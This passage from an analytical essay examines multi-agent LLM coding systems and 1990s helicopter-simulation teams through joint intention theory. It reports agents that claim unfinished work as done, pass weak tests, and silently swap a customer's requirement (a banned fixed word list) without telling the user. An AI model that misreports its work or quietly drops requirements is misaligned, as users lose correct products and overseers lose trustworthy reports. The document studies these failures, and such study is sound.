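ChatDev's agents shared a goal with each other but not with the customer who set it. The customer's request enters at the start, and after that the agents talk only among themselves. An assisting agent can ask for details before it answers, but it can only ask the agent that instructed it. This can work when the missing detail is the exact name of a software package, as in Qian and colleagues' example. It works less well for a question about what the customer wants, because the other agent knows only what the request states. If a programmer asked where the game's words should come from and the CTO told it to use a list, the two would mutually believe in a requirement that the customer had never set.

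Nothing in the definition of a joint persistent goal excludes the customer. Both parties have to want p, and a customer who does none of the work still wants the game. The contractor in Levesque and colleagues' comparison has a client of this kind. Let U be the user, T the agents treated as a single party, and p the statement that the user has a Wordle game that meets the request. Before work starts, the definition requires:

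MB(U, T, ¬p) ∧ MG(U, T, p)

The first part is easy, since everyone knows the game doesn't exist yet. The second part fails if the user and the agents understand p differently, even if both call it "a Wordle game". So the agents would have to tell the user how they understood the request and get confirmation. Repeating the request word for word would prove little, because a model can copy a sentence and then ignore it. A concrete example would be better, such as "The program will fetch each day's word from an online dictionary" or "To move a knight to f3, type Nf3".

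The commitment could also end only by mutual belief between the user and the agents, so the agents' own agreement that they had finished would no longer be enough. In the chess game, the user would discover the problem on the first move. The word list could take longer to notice. If it held 50 words and the program picked one at random each day, the chance of a repeat within ten days would be

1 − (49/50) × (48/50) × … × (41/50) ≈ 0.62

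A user who tried the game once on the day of delivery might well accept it, and would then share a false belief with the agents. To avoid this, the agents would have to tell the user where the words came from.

Whether the customer counts as a member of the team matters most when the agents can't deliver what the customer asked for. Suppose a programmer agent has no internet access and concludes that the game must use a fixed word list. If only the agents are on the team, the programmer fulfils its duty to report status by telling the other agents. Once they all believe that the original goal is impossible, they are free to commit to a game with a fixed list, and none of them has to tell the customer. If the customer is also on the team, the agents violate their teamwork obligations by making this change without telling the customer.

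The rewritten Wordle request suggests that a user's refusal to accept a program might stop the agents from declaring success but not enable them to succeed. The request named the defect in the first program, much as a dissatisfied customer would, and ChatDev repeated it. The comparison is imperfect, because a new request starts a new program, while a customer on the team could object to a particular line of the existing one.

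Joining the team would also give the user duties. They would have to tell the agents if they no longer wanted the game, and the duty to persist would give them reason to answer questions. Many people use such systems to avoid this kind of work, and Qian and colleagues designed ChatDev partly to reduce human intervention. As a reasonable compromise, the agents could ask the user to confirm the requirements at the start and the product at the end, and contact the user in between only if they think they can't meet a requirement.

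### Chess without the rules

MetaGPT's agents also wrote a chess program, but it lacked movement rules for most of the pieces. The agents' tests were too weak to expose this. The tests that Cemri and colleagues reproduce try one legal move for each kind of piece except the pawn, and no illegal moves, so a program that let a rook move anywhere on the board would pass the rook test.

The value of a test depends on how likely a faulty program is to fail it. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

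P(works | pass) / P(faulty | pass) = [P(works) / P(faulty)] × [P(pass | works) / P(pass | faulty)]

If a faulty program is as certain to pass a test as a working one, the last fraction is 1, and passing provides no evidence that the program works. For example, a program that lets rooks go anywhere will pass a test of one permitted rook move.

Suppose instead that the tester puts a rook on an empty board, picks one of the other 63 squares at random and checks whether the program correctly allows or refuses the move. A rook can reach 14 of those squares from any starting square. The faulty program would pass only if the tester picked one of those 14, a probability of 14/63, or about 22%. It would pass three such tests in a row only about 1% of the time.

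A ChatDev chess program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but failed in play. A chess program can start without errors and still have faults that appear only after someone makes a move.

Qian and colleagues' own evaluation of ChatDev had a similar weakness. They compared it with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent. They counted a program as complete if it contained no placeholder code, meaning gaps left for someone to fill in later, and as executable if it compiled and ran. To measure consistency with the request, they converted the request and the code into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, u and v, and compared the two:

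cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A higher value means that the two texts are closer in meaning. The quality score equals the product of the other three.

| System | Complete | Executable | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 50.2% | 35.8% | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 48.3% | 41.5% | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.802 | 0.395 |

By this measure, 44% of ChatDev's programs still had placeholders when the agents stopped. Some of their discussions may have ended because they reached the message limit, so the agents didn't necessarily believe that all these programs were complete.

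The consistency scores are close together, and the difference between ChatDev and the single agent isn't statistically significant. Nearly all of ChatDev's lead in quality therefore comes from producing programs that run. A Wordle program with a fixed word list and one without have the same subject and mostly the same code, so their consistency scores would probably be about the same. Qian and colleagues explain that writing tests for so many kinds of software is often impractical, which is a fair reason to use a rough measure. But the measure is least informative about the particular requirements customers add to a familiar product.

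In both chess runs, the agents shared the goal of producing a working game and came to treat that goal as achieved. As with the Flask edit, an agent that stops because of a false belief hasn't broken the duty to persist, so the test ends at the second question.

Checking can also be a joint goal, which separates FM-3.2 (skipped checks) from FM-3.3 (faulty checks). If a tester accepts the job of testing the movement rules and passes the program on knowing that it hasn't tested them, it has broken the duty to persist, even if the program works. A faulty check usually doesn't break this duty, because the tester believes it has checked the rules well.

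This run isn't a clear violation either, because MetaGPT's tests look more like the work of a tester with low standards than of one that knew it had left the job unfinished. Better tests would probably have made a difference. Once a test had failed, the agents could no longer have reasonably believed that the game worked, and the duty to persist would have required them to write the missing rules.

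### The missing library

HyperAgent's Executor, the agent that runs tests, tried to use lightgbm, a library that builds prediction models from many decision trees. The library was missing, so the Executor replaced it, but it later returned to lightgbm as if it had never made the switch.

In the theory, an agent with a persistent goal gives it up only when it comes to believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. If the Executor simply forgot its decision to work without lightgbm, it never had a persistent goal of doing so. The claim that a committed agent would have stuck to the decision is therefore true only because of how the theory defines commitment.

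Treating the definition as a design rule doesn't help much. The forgetting then counts as a violation, because the agent was required to keep the goal and didn't, but this only redescribes the fault. An agent can follow the rule only if its goals persist from one step to the next. The theory assumes that they do, but a developer has to provide the memory that preserves them.

The Executor may have kept the goal it shared with its teammates. The Planner needed a test result, and the Executor was still trying to produce one when it went back to lightgbm. But it had forgotten that the library was missing. None of the three duties requires an agent to remember what it has learned. The theory instead assumes that agents remember, through condition C in Theorem 3. An agent fails to meet that condition if it finds it can't use lightgbm and later tries again.

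On the four-question test, the team had a joint goal of getting a test result, and the Executor kept pursuing it. The Executor forgot that the library wouldn't load, but the duties don't cover remembering. Remembering would have saved some steps, though it might not have made the task succeed. The Executor could also relearn the fact easily, since trying to load the library again would produce the same error. Forgetting a customer's requirement is more dangerous, because a program that uses a word list the customer had forbidden still runs without an error.

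A developer could have the software record each decision with the reason for it, and include both in every later prompt. An agent that sees only the decision may reverse it. ChatDev passes on solutions without the discussions behind them, so that agents don't get too much text. A later agent would then see the replacement library in the code but not the error that led to it, and might restore lightgbm because it seemed the more natural choice.

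An agent with a complete record may still not use it. Every ChatDev role prompt included the task's ban on a fixed word bank, and the agents still used a list. FM-1.4 covers both agents that no longer have the earlier messages in their history and agents that disregard messages they still have. To distinguish the two, an annotator would need to see the exact text the model received just before it returned to lightgbm. More memory would help only if the earlier exchange was missing from that text.

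### A solved problem exchanged for another

An agent that has lost part of its history returns to an earlier point in its work. In task derailment (FM-2.3), by contrast, the agents switch to a different objective, though they may remember everything that came before. In one run on AG2, for example, the agents solved a math problem about a market and then replaced it with another problem.

Whether this broke a duty depends on what the agents were jointly committed to. If their goal was only to find the answer, and they mutually believed that they had found it, their commitment was over and they were free to work on something else. But a person who sets a math problem wants to receive the answer, so the goal more naturally includes submitting it. In that case, an agent that started on another problem broke the duty to persist if it knew the team hadn't submitted the answer, but not if it thought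 the first problem was completely finished.

The market run is the best candidate in this group for a task that keeping a duty would have saved. The agents already had a solution and, if it was correct, only had to submit it before doing anything else, whereas the chess teams would still have had to write a working game.

Counting the user as a teammate would help here too, since a user who had asked about a market would notice an answer to a different question. If no user is available, a program could store the original problem and show it with the proposed answer to an agent that hadn't taken part in the conversation. That agent might still misjudge the answer, but it would have only the original problem to compare the answer with.

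## Helicopter teams of the 1990s: the duties written into software

Developers usually put the rules of teamwork for language-model agents in a prompt, and the agents may not follow them. In the mid-1990s Tambe wrote such rules into program code. His agents flew helicopters in a commercial simulator for military training, where people and hundreds of other software agents could join the same exercise.

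In the main task, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flew from its base to a holding point. One or two scouts went ahead to inspect the battle position. After the scouts reported back, the others flew forward and attacked, and then the company returned to base together.

Each pilot chose among operators, which are small plans with rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop. The operators described only the pilot's own activities, so Tambe's group added teamwork by hand, one situation at a time. One such addition was a plan for a scout to tell the waiting pilots that it had finished. This was enough for two or three pilots facing few enemies. With more helicopters and harder missions, the teams began to fail, although most pilots' actions made sense on their own.

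### Nine failures

Tambe describes nine failures from 1995 and 1996. In one, the commander broke off a fight and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. Similarly, ChatDev's product officer closed a discussion that the chief executive hadn't finished. Both agents ended a joint activity without establishing mutual belief that it was over.

In another run, a pilot shot an enemy vehicle that the company meant to avoid. It told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour. The duty to report status required the pilot to tell the others, because its shot had made the detour pointless. The duty doesn't cover the fact about the username that the phone agent in AppWorld kept to itself, because that fact was merely helpful.

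A third company waited indefinitely for a report from its only scout, which had crashed into a hillside. Like the Assistant in the ribbon conversation, it depended on a partner that could never supply what it needed. None of the three duties would have helped. The scout couldn't report, and the others had nothing to report because they didn't believe the mission was impossible. They needed to infer from the crash that the plan had failed.

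The remaining failures were similar:

- One pilot processed its orders early and took off without the others.
- Busy pilots missed their commander's instructions.
- Two companies shared a radio channel by accident, and one of them hung after losing its commander's first message.
- A scout that was the sole survivor inspected the position and waited for a company that no longer existed.
- Orders named no scout, so everyone waited for a report that nobody was going to make.
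- A whole company ran out of ammunition without concluding that its mission was over.

Tambe's group first tried adding more special-purpose plans. But they had to see each failure happen before they could write a plan for it, and the plans were hard to reuse in other tasks.

### How STEAM works

Tambe's alternative was STEAM (a "Shell for Teamwork"), a general model of teamwork written as 283 rules. Each pilot had these rules in addition to its knowledge of flying.

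STEAM adds team operators, which represent actions by a whole team or subteam. Attacking the enemy is a team operator, while hiding one's own helicopter behind a hill remains an individual one. Each pilot also keeps a team state, its own record of what it assumes the team mutually believes. Only a team's operators can change that team's state.

To start a team operator, the leader broadcasts a request and commits itself. The other pilots wait for the request, then broadcast their own commitments in turn. Once all have committed, they have a joint intention and begin work. If this takes too long, the leader repeats the request. The pilots don't negotiate, and a pilot that would have chosen a different operator goes along with the leader. STEAM therefore has no way to settle who is right in a disagreement like the one in the painter problem.

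When one pilot learns something that ends the team's plan, the program has that pilot tell the others. Suppose a pilot flying home sees enemy tanks on the route. The program finds that this belief matches a condition that makes the flight plan unachievable and isn't yet in the team state. The pilot then broadcasts that the flight plan is over and updates the team state, which ends the operator. The message includes the tanks' position and direction because the developers had declared that the next step, evading the tanks, depends on them.

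STEAM also monitors roles. For each team operator, developers specify whether the team needs every role (an AND-combination), needs only one of several (an OR-combination), or has some roles that depend on others. For example, the operator for waiting while scouts inspect the battle position is an AND-combination of scouting and waiting, so if the scout crashes, its teammates can infer that the operator has become unachievable.

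The team then forms a joint intention to repair the plan. Pilots look for a teammate or subteam that can fill the missing role and has no critical duties elsewhere. The substitute announces the change and drops any commitments that conflict with the new role. When the orders named no scout, another subteam could volunteer. When the only scout had crashed, no repair was possible, so the company declared complete failure and flew home together.

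| Part of STEAM | Origin | Failures it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Request and confirmation before starting | Joint intentions | The early take-off, the missed instructions, the lost radio message |
| Message on discovering that an activity is over | Joint intentions | The commander's solo return, the needless detour |
| Agreement on each step of the plan | Joint intentions, arranged in a hierarchy like that of SharedPlans | None singled out |
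| Extra facts that the next step needs | SharedPlans' concern with helping teammates, reduced to links that developers declare | None singled out |
| Role monitoring and repair | STEAM's own role rules, with SharedPlans' treatment of unassigned tasks | The crashed scout, the lone scout, the missing assignment, the lack of ammunition |
| Weighing the cost of messages | Decision theory | None of the nine |

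The duties of joint intention theory were thus not enough to address four of the nine failures. A team can be fully committed and still not notice that it has lost an essential member.

### When a message is worth sending

A pilot that announced every development would flood the radio and might reveal its position to the enemy. STEAM therefore compares the expected result of sending a message with that of staying silent. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending an activity properly, C_c the cost of a message, C_mt the cost of miscoordination if some members don't know that the activity is over, and τ the probability that they don't know:

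EU(send) = B − C_c

EU(stay silent) = B − τ × C_mt

The pilot should send the message if

τ × C_mt > C_c

Tambe's pilots used only the values low, medium and high, but made-up numbers can illustrate the rule. Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 2 points. When the company reaches a waypoint on a clear day, there is a 5% chance that a teammate hasn't noticed, and the resulting confusion would lose the team 10 points. The expected loss from silence is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, less than the penalty for a message, so the pilot says nothing. In fog the chance might rise to 60%, and the expected loss of 6 points would justify a message. Even on the clear day, an enemy tank is worth reporting if missing it would lose the team 100 points, since 0.05 × 100 = 5.

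A pilot may also be unsure whether a tank is really a threat. If δ is the probability that it is, and C_n the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition for telling the team to abandon its activity becomes

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

When this condition fails, the pilot can send a weaker message that warns of a threat without ending the activity. The 1990 theory covers only two cases, believing a goal is impossible and not believing it, so the warning is a useful addition for any agent that has doubts.

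Tambe argues that silence doesn't necessarily violate the theory, because the theory requires mutual belief, not messages. This defence works when everyone has seen the waypoint, but in the clear-day example the pilot accepts a 5% chance that someone has missed it. In Tambe's pseudocode, a pilot that decides to stay silent still records the unreported fact in its team state, as if everyone knew it. STEAM relaxes the duty to report wherever the drawbacks of a report would outweigh its likely benefits.

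### How well the teams performed

Tambe used STEAM for three kinds of team: the attack company, a group of up to 16 transport and escort helicopters, and an 11-player team in simulated soccer. The transport group reused all 283 rules and needed no new ones for coordination. The soccer team used only 110, or 38%, partly because the players were poor at recognising what their teammates were doing. The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and expert pilots reviewed them favourably.

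In test runs of the attack mission, STEAM dealt with all nine listed failures and avoided almost all the others seen in the earlier version. But Tambe doesn't report how often either version failed, so the size of the improvement is unknown. He also built both versions himself, and the general model benefited from what he had learned from the failures of the hand-written plans.

In controlled experiments, he compared the number of messages sent by three versions of a four-helicopter team under six conditions, which varied visibility, message cost, radio channels and mission demands. "Balanced" pilots used the cost rule, "cautious" pilots always sent a message, and "reckless" pilots sent one only when a mistake would be very harmful.

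The balanced team completed its mission under all six conditions, sending more messages in poor visibility and fewer when messages carried a higher penalty. The cautious team also succeeded every time, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions, because a pilot did not send a message the others needed.

The cautious pilots came closest to following joint intention theory literally, and their method scaled badly. Tambe limited each team to one computer, and the simulation fell behind real time once a cautious team had more than six helicopters in the attack task or more than seven in the transport task.

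In one transport scenario, the reckless team also succeeded, with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. The reckless team failed when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports reached the meeting point late. All three versions ran on STEAM, so these experiments are evidence about how much a committed team should communicate, but they don't compare joint intentions with another theory of teamwork.

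### Jennings and the power network

Nick Jennings had already built a system on joint intentions, GRATE\*, for managing the transport of electricity. *Specification and Implementation of a Belief-Desire-Joint-Intention Architecture for Collaborative Problem Solving* (Jennings, 1993) describes an architecture that gives joint intentions a central role in the agents' decisions, alongside individual beliefs, desires and intentions. In GRATE\*, an organiser agent detects that a problem needs joint action, sets up a team and obtains the members' commitments.

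Jennings called his model joint responsibility. Its agents commit separately to the goal and to the plan for reaching it, because they should respond differently depending on which one fails. If a plan for restoring power fails, the team may still have another way to restore it. Tambe objects that the model allows for only two levels, a joint goal and a joint plan, whereas his helicopter missions had joint activities nested several levels deep. GRATE\* also seems to have focused on a team of three agents.

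Jennings's evaluation was in one respect better designed to test the theory than Tambe's, because it included groups without joint responsibility. *Using Joint Responsibility to Coordinate Collaborative Problem Solving in Dynamic Environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1992) compared responsible teams with selfish problem solvers and with communities whose cooperation merely emerged from their interactions. The agents worked in changing conditions with partial and imprecise information. In experiments that Jennings published in 1995, joint responsibility wasted less of the group's effort than the alternatives did, according to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). One would expect this result if agents tell each other when a task is over. But the experiments covered only one kind of problem, and the result may depend on how few resources it took to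 send messages there.

### Measuring the theory against the best policy

Pynadath and Tambe examined this dependence with a mathematical model of a team whose members share a single score. At each step, the agents observe what they can, may send messages, and then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, but sending one may lower the score. Mutual belief matters only if it raises the score.

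The theory becomes unnecessary if sending messages carries no penalty. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no team can then do better than one whose agents send each other everything they observe. Such a team could work out what each member of a less communicative team would have known at every step, take the same actions, and earn the same score. It might also use the extra information to find better actions. Because the agents don't have to decide which discoveries to report, a duty to report particular ones adds nothing. The duty is also redundant if every agent can see the whole situation for itself.

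To study the cases in between, they simulated two helicopters, called Escort and Transport, flying to the same destination. An enemy radar stands at one of eight points along the way, and neither pilot knows which. Escort can destroy the radar. Transport must fly low and at half speed to avoid detection until it knows that the radar has been destroyed. The team earns points for each step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so delays lower its score. Escort's only decision about communication is whether to report that it has destroyed the radar.

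Pynadath and Tambe varied two settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 121 combinations. One was the penalty for sending the message, and the other was observability, which governs how likely Transport is to see the destruction for itself. For each combination, they compared several policies with a "locally optimal" policy, which calculates whether reporting at the moment of discovery will raise the expected score.

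| Policy | When Escort reports | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings | Always | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Silent | Never | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | If the cost rule is satisfied | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | If the cost rule is satisfied | 0.083 | 0.587 |

On average, always reporting did no better than never reporting. That average weights every combination equally, including ones that may be rare in practice, so it doesn't show that the duty to report is useless. Always reporting did worst when the penalty for sending a message was high and Transport could see well. The largest loss in the table occurred because Transport was certain to see the destruction anyway and sending the message subtracted 1 point. Never reporting did worst when the penalty was low and Transport could see little.

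STEAM lost much less on average than either fixed policy, but it was still crude, because for any given message penalty and observability it either always reported or never did. The locally optimal policy also depended on where Transport was. If Transport hadn't seen the destruction, a report saved it nine steps when the radar was at the first of the eight points, but only five when it was at the last. A message with a high penalty can therefore be worth sending early in the flight but not later.

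In many of the combinations, the locally optimal Escort sometimes did not tell Transport that the radar had been destroyed. In those cases, establishing mutual belief about the destruction, as joint intention theory requires, would have lowered the team's expected score.

A search through all possible policies found an even better one for cases where Transport could see well. Escort waits one step after destroying the radar, watches how far Transport moves, and sends the message if Transport is still flying slowly. This raised the score by only 0.011 on average, and the search took more than 150 minutes, compared with less than 5 seconds for the locally optimal policy. Still, it is sensible to check whether a teammate already knows something before telling it, and the researchers hadn't programmed Escort to do this.

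The test covers only one message, about a goal the team has achieved. Failing to report that a goal is impossible could waste more effort, since teammates might work on it indefinitely, whereas Transport always arrives eventually.

### Renewing commitments in large teams

STEAM's pilots must also exchange messages to start a joint activity, and they may have to exchange them again whenever plans change. Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2005) object in *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that this can overload large, widely scattered teams. If all members must renew their commitments every time a plan changes, the harm from messages and delays may outweigh the benefits of coordination.

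The arithmetic supports their concern. If each of n agents has to broadcast its commitment to all the others, one renewal takes n × (n − 1) deliveries, which is 12 for a team of four, 240 for 16 and 9,900 for 100.

STEAM has two ways to reduce this load. Only the subteam carrying out an activity has to commit to it, and the pilots can skip the exchange when they probably share the commitment already, for example when they have just finished a step together and only one step can follow. These savings are smallest when an unexpected event affects the whole team. Dutta and colleagues didn't test their objection to STEAM. They compared their own method, in which agents share information after completing a task, with methods for routing telephone calls.

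### What carries over to language-model agents

STEAM could enforce the duties because each pilot's beliefs and goals were in data structures that code could inspect. A rule only had to check whether a private belief matched a stopping condition and was missing from the team state. A language-model agent has no comparable data structures. If it writes "I couldn't get this to work", a program can't easily tell whether the agent has classed the goal as impossible or is about to try again. A developer could use a second language model to judge this, but that model could misread the sentence too.

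Ordinary code can do some of STEAM's work without reading agents' beliefs. It can hold back work until every agent has confirmed, resend a request that gets no answer, and detect that an agent has crashed or that nobody has a necessary role. Six of the nine helicopter failures were problems that such code can address: the early take-off, the missed instructions, the lost radio message, the two strandings after helicopters were lost, and the missing assignment. The language-model failures in the earlier case studies, however, mostly involve agents that are running normally but misjudge something.

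STEAM also has no remedy for false beliefs. If HyperAgent's Editor had run under STEAM's rules, its false report of a finished edit would have entered the team state as an achievement. STEAM might have helped the phone agent more, because the failed login would have triggered a report, which could have included the correct form of username. But a developer would have had to foresee that the next attempt needed this information and declare the link in advance.

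The cost rule is easier to adapt. When language-model agents run inside one program, the software has an exact record of which messages each has received, so it can estimate τ better than a pilot guessing what others have seen. It still can't determine whether an agent took a message into account.

Sharing everything may not be best for such agents, even though sending messages takes almost no resources. The proof that full sharing is best assumes that agents remember and correctly use all they receive. A language model may overlook what matters in a long history, so a message mainly burdens the agent that reads it. Tambe's rule supports ChatDev's practice of passing on solutions without the discussions behind them for most of the conversation, but not for the few lines whose loss could lead a later agent to undo the work, such as the reason for rejecting a library.

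## Recent language-model agents that can talk and make promises

Unlike STEAM's pilots, language-model agents usually have only a message channel and a prompt to make them cooperate. Experiments with models from 2025 suggest that this isn't enough. The agents send plenty of messages but often leave out information their partners need or lose track of what their partners have told them.

### Two programmers and one code base

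*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents add different features to the same program. Experienced programmers wrote tests for every feature and a solution that includes all the features, which shows that the features are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict because they change overlapping code.

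Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. It can't look at its partner's copy, but it can send a message at any time, and the partner reads it before taking its next step. Once both agents have stopped, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The prompt tells both agents that their work will be merged and tested, and that they must prevent conflicts. They must share their plans early, with exact line numbers, and send a final status message before they stop. These instructions come close to the duties to keep the action mutually known and to report status. Khatua and colleagues developed the wording by addressing failures as they observed them, but found that better prompts helped only marginally.

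They also gave both features to a single agent, which did better with every model:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

The percentages in this table come from the paper's counts of solved tasks. The paper reports an average loss of 30% in its abstract and 41% in an appendix that adjusts for difficulty. It also reports a loss of about 50% for the leading models. Adding up the counts for all five models gives a loss of 46%.

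Not all of this loss is due to poor teamwork. The single agent read both descriptions and had all the code in one place, so it could test the features together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a proof by Ao and colleagues (2026) that when two designs give their agents different information, a difference in results can't be attributed to coordination alone. The pairs could have reduced this disadvantage by sending each other their feature descriptions, but they still couldn't have run the combined program.

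Even perfect teamwork might have had limited benefits, because GPT-5 failed 337 of the 652 tasks when working alone. If good teamwork had only brought pairs of GPT-5 agents up to the level of the single agent, they would have completed 132 more tasks.

Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is to be expected if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply

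0.686^(3/2) ≈ 0.57 for three, and 0.686² ≈ 0.47 for four

The actual rates were well below this, so the additional agents probably also made coordination harder.

### Where to edit and what to write

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, split about evenly between plans, questions and updates. Khatua and colleagues also tested the agents without communication and found no significant difference in success for any model.

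That result partly reflects how the researchers merged the code. With the standard merging method, messages raised GPT-5's merge success from 13.9% to 20.4%. When standard merging failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, then used a small language model to resolve any remaining conflicts. After these repairs, GPT-5's rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The repairs made up for the conflicts that messages would have prevented, so a team that relied on standard merging would have gained more from messages.

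The most useful messages were early and specific. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't, and the difference held at almost every level of difficulty. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions per plan they shared. Pairs may ask questions because they are already having trouble, so these figures don't show that agents should ask fewer.

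The agents often agreed on where to edit without agreeing on what to write, so a task could fail even when their edits didn't conflict. In one task, they had to extend `groupby`, a function in the Jinja template library that can, for example, group users by city. Agent 1 was adding a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities and should be off by default. Agent 2 was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words in total, mostly about line numbers. Agent 2 then added both options to its own copy and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent corrected this, and the task failed.

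Khatua and colleagues write that the agents never discussed the default, but also report that Agent 1 had stated the correct value. If Agent 1 noticed the error in Agent 2's report, the duty to persist required it to object, since it knew the combined function would be wrong. If Agent 1 overlooked the error, it broke no duty. The researchers think a single clear message would have prevented the failure. That may be too optimistic, since Agent 2 had apparently already disregarded the correct value once.

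The prompt may be partly responsible. It includes repeated instructions to prevent merge conflicts, which the agents got better at, but none to check that their features work together.

### A promise about two parameters

In another run, agent A told agent B that it would add two parameters, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to the function that sets up an object. It later reported, with a check mark, that it had added both. After the merge, the function had `fallback_processor` but not `max_batch_size`, and the tests failed because they used both. Khatua and colleagues call this a broken commitment.

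On the first of the four questions, there is good evidence that the agents had a joint goal. Both knew that their work would be merged and tested, and A had said exactly what it would contribute. The published messages don't include B's acceptance, but B didn't object.

It is much less clear what A believed. If A knew it had left out `max_batch_size`, it broke the duty to persist by stopping. But its confident report suggests it thought the job was done, in which case it made the same kind of mistake as HyperAgent's Editor. The published example shows only the merged code, so it is also possible that A added the parameter and the merge removed it.

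If A was mistaken, it failed to check its work, and none of the three duties covers that. Checking could well have changed the outcome, at least if the parameter was missing from A's copy, because reading the line back from the file would have exposed the omission and adding one parameter is easy. So a broken promise doesn't establish a violation of joint intention theory, even when the promise is explicit and the result is plainly missing.

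B couldn't check A's claim because it couldn't see A's copy. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages, agree on exact insertion points and test the combined code before declaring it safe. They didn't test these measures. Some successful pairs did something similar without being told to. For example, both agents confirmed who would do what, much as Tambe's pilots confirmed a joint commitment before starting. The researchers describe such behaviour as rare.

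They also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. They attributed 32% of the failures to agents not doing what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. In the other 42%, agents had been told clearly about their partner's work but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it. A stricter duty to report would probably have made little difference in those cases, because the partner had already reported its plans and, as in the painter problem, the agent didn't use what it had been told.

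Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of a program has to rely on such claims. This hypothesis wouldn't explain why agents also fail to do what they promised.

### Facts that nobody knows are missing

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study a different failure. Each member of a group has some facts that the others lack, and the facts they all share point to the wrong answer, so the group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis showing that these groups talk much more about shared facts than about facts that only one member has.

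Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted these tasks for language-model agents. In one, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City and East Town are well prepared for evacuees, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

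- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single fact rules out a route. The prompts don't reveal that the agents have different information.

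The full benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from earlier studies and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with only one agent's share of them. Across 15 models, agents chose the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. The best group, running on Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. Models that reasoned better individually didn't reliably do better in groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between its group score and its score as a single agent with all the facts, at 75 points.

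People find these tasks hard too. On the three hand-written tasks, 38.5% of human participants chose correctly after a 15-minute group chat, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1. When given all the facts from the start, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%.

The evacuation task has a clear joint goal, because the instructions stress coordination and promise a bonus if everyone chooses correctly. But the agent that knows about the dam has no reason to think the goal is achieved or impossible, so the duty to report status doesn't apply. The duty to persist would give the agent reason to mention the dam if it realised the others didn't know about it, but it can't know this unless somebody says so. Once all four agents have settled on East Town, they mutually believe they have achieved their goal, and their commitment properly ends. They can therefore fail without any of them breaking a duty,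 even though they would probably have succeeded if they had shared the four facts.

### Asking agents to share, and making them share

On the three hand-written tasks, telling GPT-4.1's agents in the prompt that their information differed raised their accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. But the standard prompt limited each message to one or two sentences, which left little room for an agent with eight facts to share, so the experiment may understate what a plain instruction can achieve.

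An agent also needs to think about which of its facts the others might lack. *BASIS* (2026), which uses the same 65 tasks, instructs agents to consider what evidence each of the others might have or lack, and what they might currently believe. This would help an agent act on the duty to persist, because an agent that suspects a teammate doesn't know about the dam has a reason to mention it.

Li and colleagues also tested three changes to the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In the first, a "secretary" agent summarised the discussion after each round. In the second, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted. In the third, the software added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message.

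| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and objections first | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

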